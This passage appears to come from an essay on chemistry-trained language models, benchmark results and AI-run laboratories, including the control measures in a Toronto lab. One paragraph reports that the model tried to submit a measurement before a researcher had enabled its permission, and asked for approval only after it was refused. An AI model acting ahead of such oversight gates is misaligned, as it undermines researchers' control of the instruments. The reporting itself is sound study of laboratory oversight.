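The leading language models learn from general text, and developers usually make a chemistry model by training a general one further. *Chem-R* (2025) describes how early work found chemical knowledge in general models, which led researchers to build specialised versions. It also reports that chemistry lags well behind mathematics and programming, largely because there is less specialised training data.

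*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 general models with 11 chemistry models, all with openly available parameters, on 5,111 questions about the structure of molecules. Some questions ask how many rings a molecule has or which atoms those rings contain, and others ask for a molecule with certain features. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Counting | Locating | Designing | Overall |
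|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, high effort | General | 120 billion | 46.8 | 42.5 | 53.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high effort | General | 20 billion | 39.1 | 32.7 | 35.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-3 30B | General | 30 billion | 23.0 | 16.5 | 29.4 | 22.7 |
| ChemDFM-R | Chemistry | 14 billion | 12.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Ether0 | Chemistry | 24 billion | 3.2 | 0.1 | 17.5 | 6.5 |
| TxGemma | Chemistry | 27 billion | 7.0 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

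GPT-OSS 20B is smaller than Ether0 but scored more than five times as high, so size doesn't explain the gap. Longer reasoning explains some of it, since GPT-OSS 20B scored only 27.2 percent at medium effort. The fairest comparison is between each chemistry model and the general model it came from. Bartmann and colleagues found that chemistry training generally lowered scores. ChemDFM-R was the only one to improve, and only slightly. On average, the chemistry models also gave answers in the required form 18 percentage points less often, so they had lost some of their ability to follow instructions.

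Chemistry training helps with the kind of material it covers. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) tested models on different ways of writing molecules, the most common of which is SMILES, a single line of text. When retrieving molecules written in SMILES, a general model scored 27 percent, while two versions of ChemDFM, built from that model with chemistry training, scored 72 and 80 percent. At recognising tautomers, forms of a molecule that readily turn into one another, the general model scored 26 percent and the two ChemDFM versions 88 and 95 percent. But the same training seems to have made the model worse at handling more structured formats. Ether0, another chemistry-trained model, did worse than its starting model on essentially every task.

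None of these chemistry models is a STEM AI. Each was first trained on a great deal of general text, so specialising it narrowed its skills without removing what it had learned about people. The comparisons therefore can't show how well a model would do if it were trained only on science from the start. The shortage of chemical data suggests that it would struggle, at least if it learned the way current models do. The filtered models give more reason for optimism because they lost one subject and kept their other abilities, but a STEM AI would require removing far more than one subject.

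RDKit, ordinary chemistry software that contains no information about people, gets full marks on *MolecularIQ* because Bartmann and colleagues used it to compute the correct answers. General models still have large gaps in chemistry. On *ChemInsight* (2026), the models tested earned 11.6 to 27.8 percent of the available points for the scope of their answers, and GPT-5 earned 6.9 percent for depth. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models should do better, but narrow tools remain very competitive on tasks that people can specify exactly.

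### Who runs the laboratory

The first AI-run laboratories were closer to LaVictoire's cabinet than current ones. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes CAMEO, a system that looked for new inorganic materials using Bayesian active learning. This statistical method picks the experiments expected to reveal the most about how a material's composition and structure affect its properties. A system like this has no information about people because nobody gave it any, which was a side effect of designing it for efficiency.

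Language models brought knowledge of the wider world into laboratory systems. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) describes Coscientist, which connected GPT-4 to internet search, instrument manuals and laboratory robots. It also covers ORGANA, which controlled robots through procedures such as measuring acidity and a 19-step electrochemical study, and A-Lab, which made 36 of the 57 new inorganic compounds it attempted. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), such laboratories show that language models can complete parts of the research cycle in a limited setting, though they don't amount to a general scientist that works unattended. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which models that answered scientific questions well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

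Broad reading can save a lot of laboratory time. *A Materials Scientist Dares to Hand the Laboratory to AI* (Sun Tao, 2026), a report in Chinese, describes work at Duke University with Google's Co-Scientist. Students growing very thin semiconductor crystals expected to spend months finding the right settings. The AI used published papers and a description of the laboratory's equipment to choose settings, and the crystals grew on the first attempt. The group's leader, Haozhe Wang, says people are still an important part of the process. The AI drew on scientific literature and knowledge of a furnace, both of which a STEM AI could have.

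*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Toronto, gives the clearest account of how such a laboratory limits its AI. A general language model, Claude Opus 5, helped search for the best way to make an orange dye component. Chemists prepared 28 small wells to test six oxidising agents at four strengths each, plus four controls. The model chose the order of measurement, sent wells to a real instrument and interpreted the results.

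The model once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. Potassium permanganate yielded the most product, and the best wells of the next three agents yielded only about 7 or 8 percent as much. Three organic chemists agreed with the model's identification of the product.

The researchers had told the model to measure every well, so they tested its choices by replaying the stored results with a limit on measurements. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It found the best well every time when allowed eight or more measurements. Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with Bayesian optimisation or any other informed method, so the result can't show whether a general model chooses better than a narrow optimiser like CAMEO.

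One replay also shows how hard it is to tell a system what people want. When the model was allowed 28 measurements, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st. This was reasonable as a full survey but a slow way to find the best well. The researchers conclude that a human expert has to make the priority clear, even to a model that knows a great deal about people.

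The Toronto laboratory limits what the model does. A researcher approves the goal, the method, the permitted wells and the number of measurements, and software checks every request before it reaches the instrument. During the physical experiment, the model used its tools 465 times, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. In one case, the model tried to submit a measurement before a researcher had switched on its permission to act, then posted a request for approval after it was refused. Nobody had to use the emergency stop. The checks don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

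The laboratory restricts the model's access to its records by project, but otherwise it adds to what the model knows, providing a search tool for scientific papers and a general web search. Coscientist also had internet search. LaVictoire proposed capping what a model knows about people or the outside world, but none of the language-model laboratories described here appears to do so. BroadBox, a project at the Broad Institute, builds "science sandboxes" in which AI agents run experiments against a sealed source of answers, but it seals the answers to test how well the agents investigate.

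Some current designs closely resemble what Drexler's appendix describes. *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin* (2026) presents CatDT, which keeps its language-model agents separate from specialised tools for simulating catalysts. CatDT takes 5 to 30 minutes per catalyst on one graphics processor, and its results on seven benchmarks were between half and twice the experimental values. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) proposes a larger version, with fast simulators for easy cases, quantum computers for hard ones and a robot laboratory to test the best candidates.

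In that vision, however, a language model that has read the scientific literature directs the whole process, whereas Drexler put knowledge of people in a module that did no engineering. In Toronto, the same model searches the web, talks to the researchers and chooses what to measure next. At the company Ginkgo Bioworks, the model also writes entries in the laboratory notebook, according to *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026).
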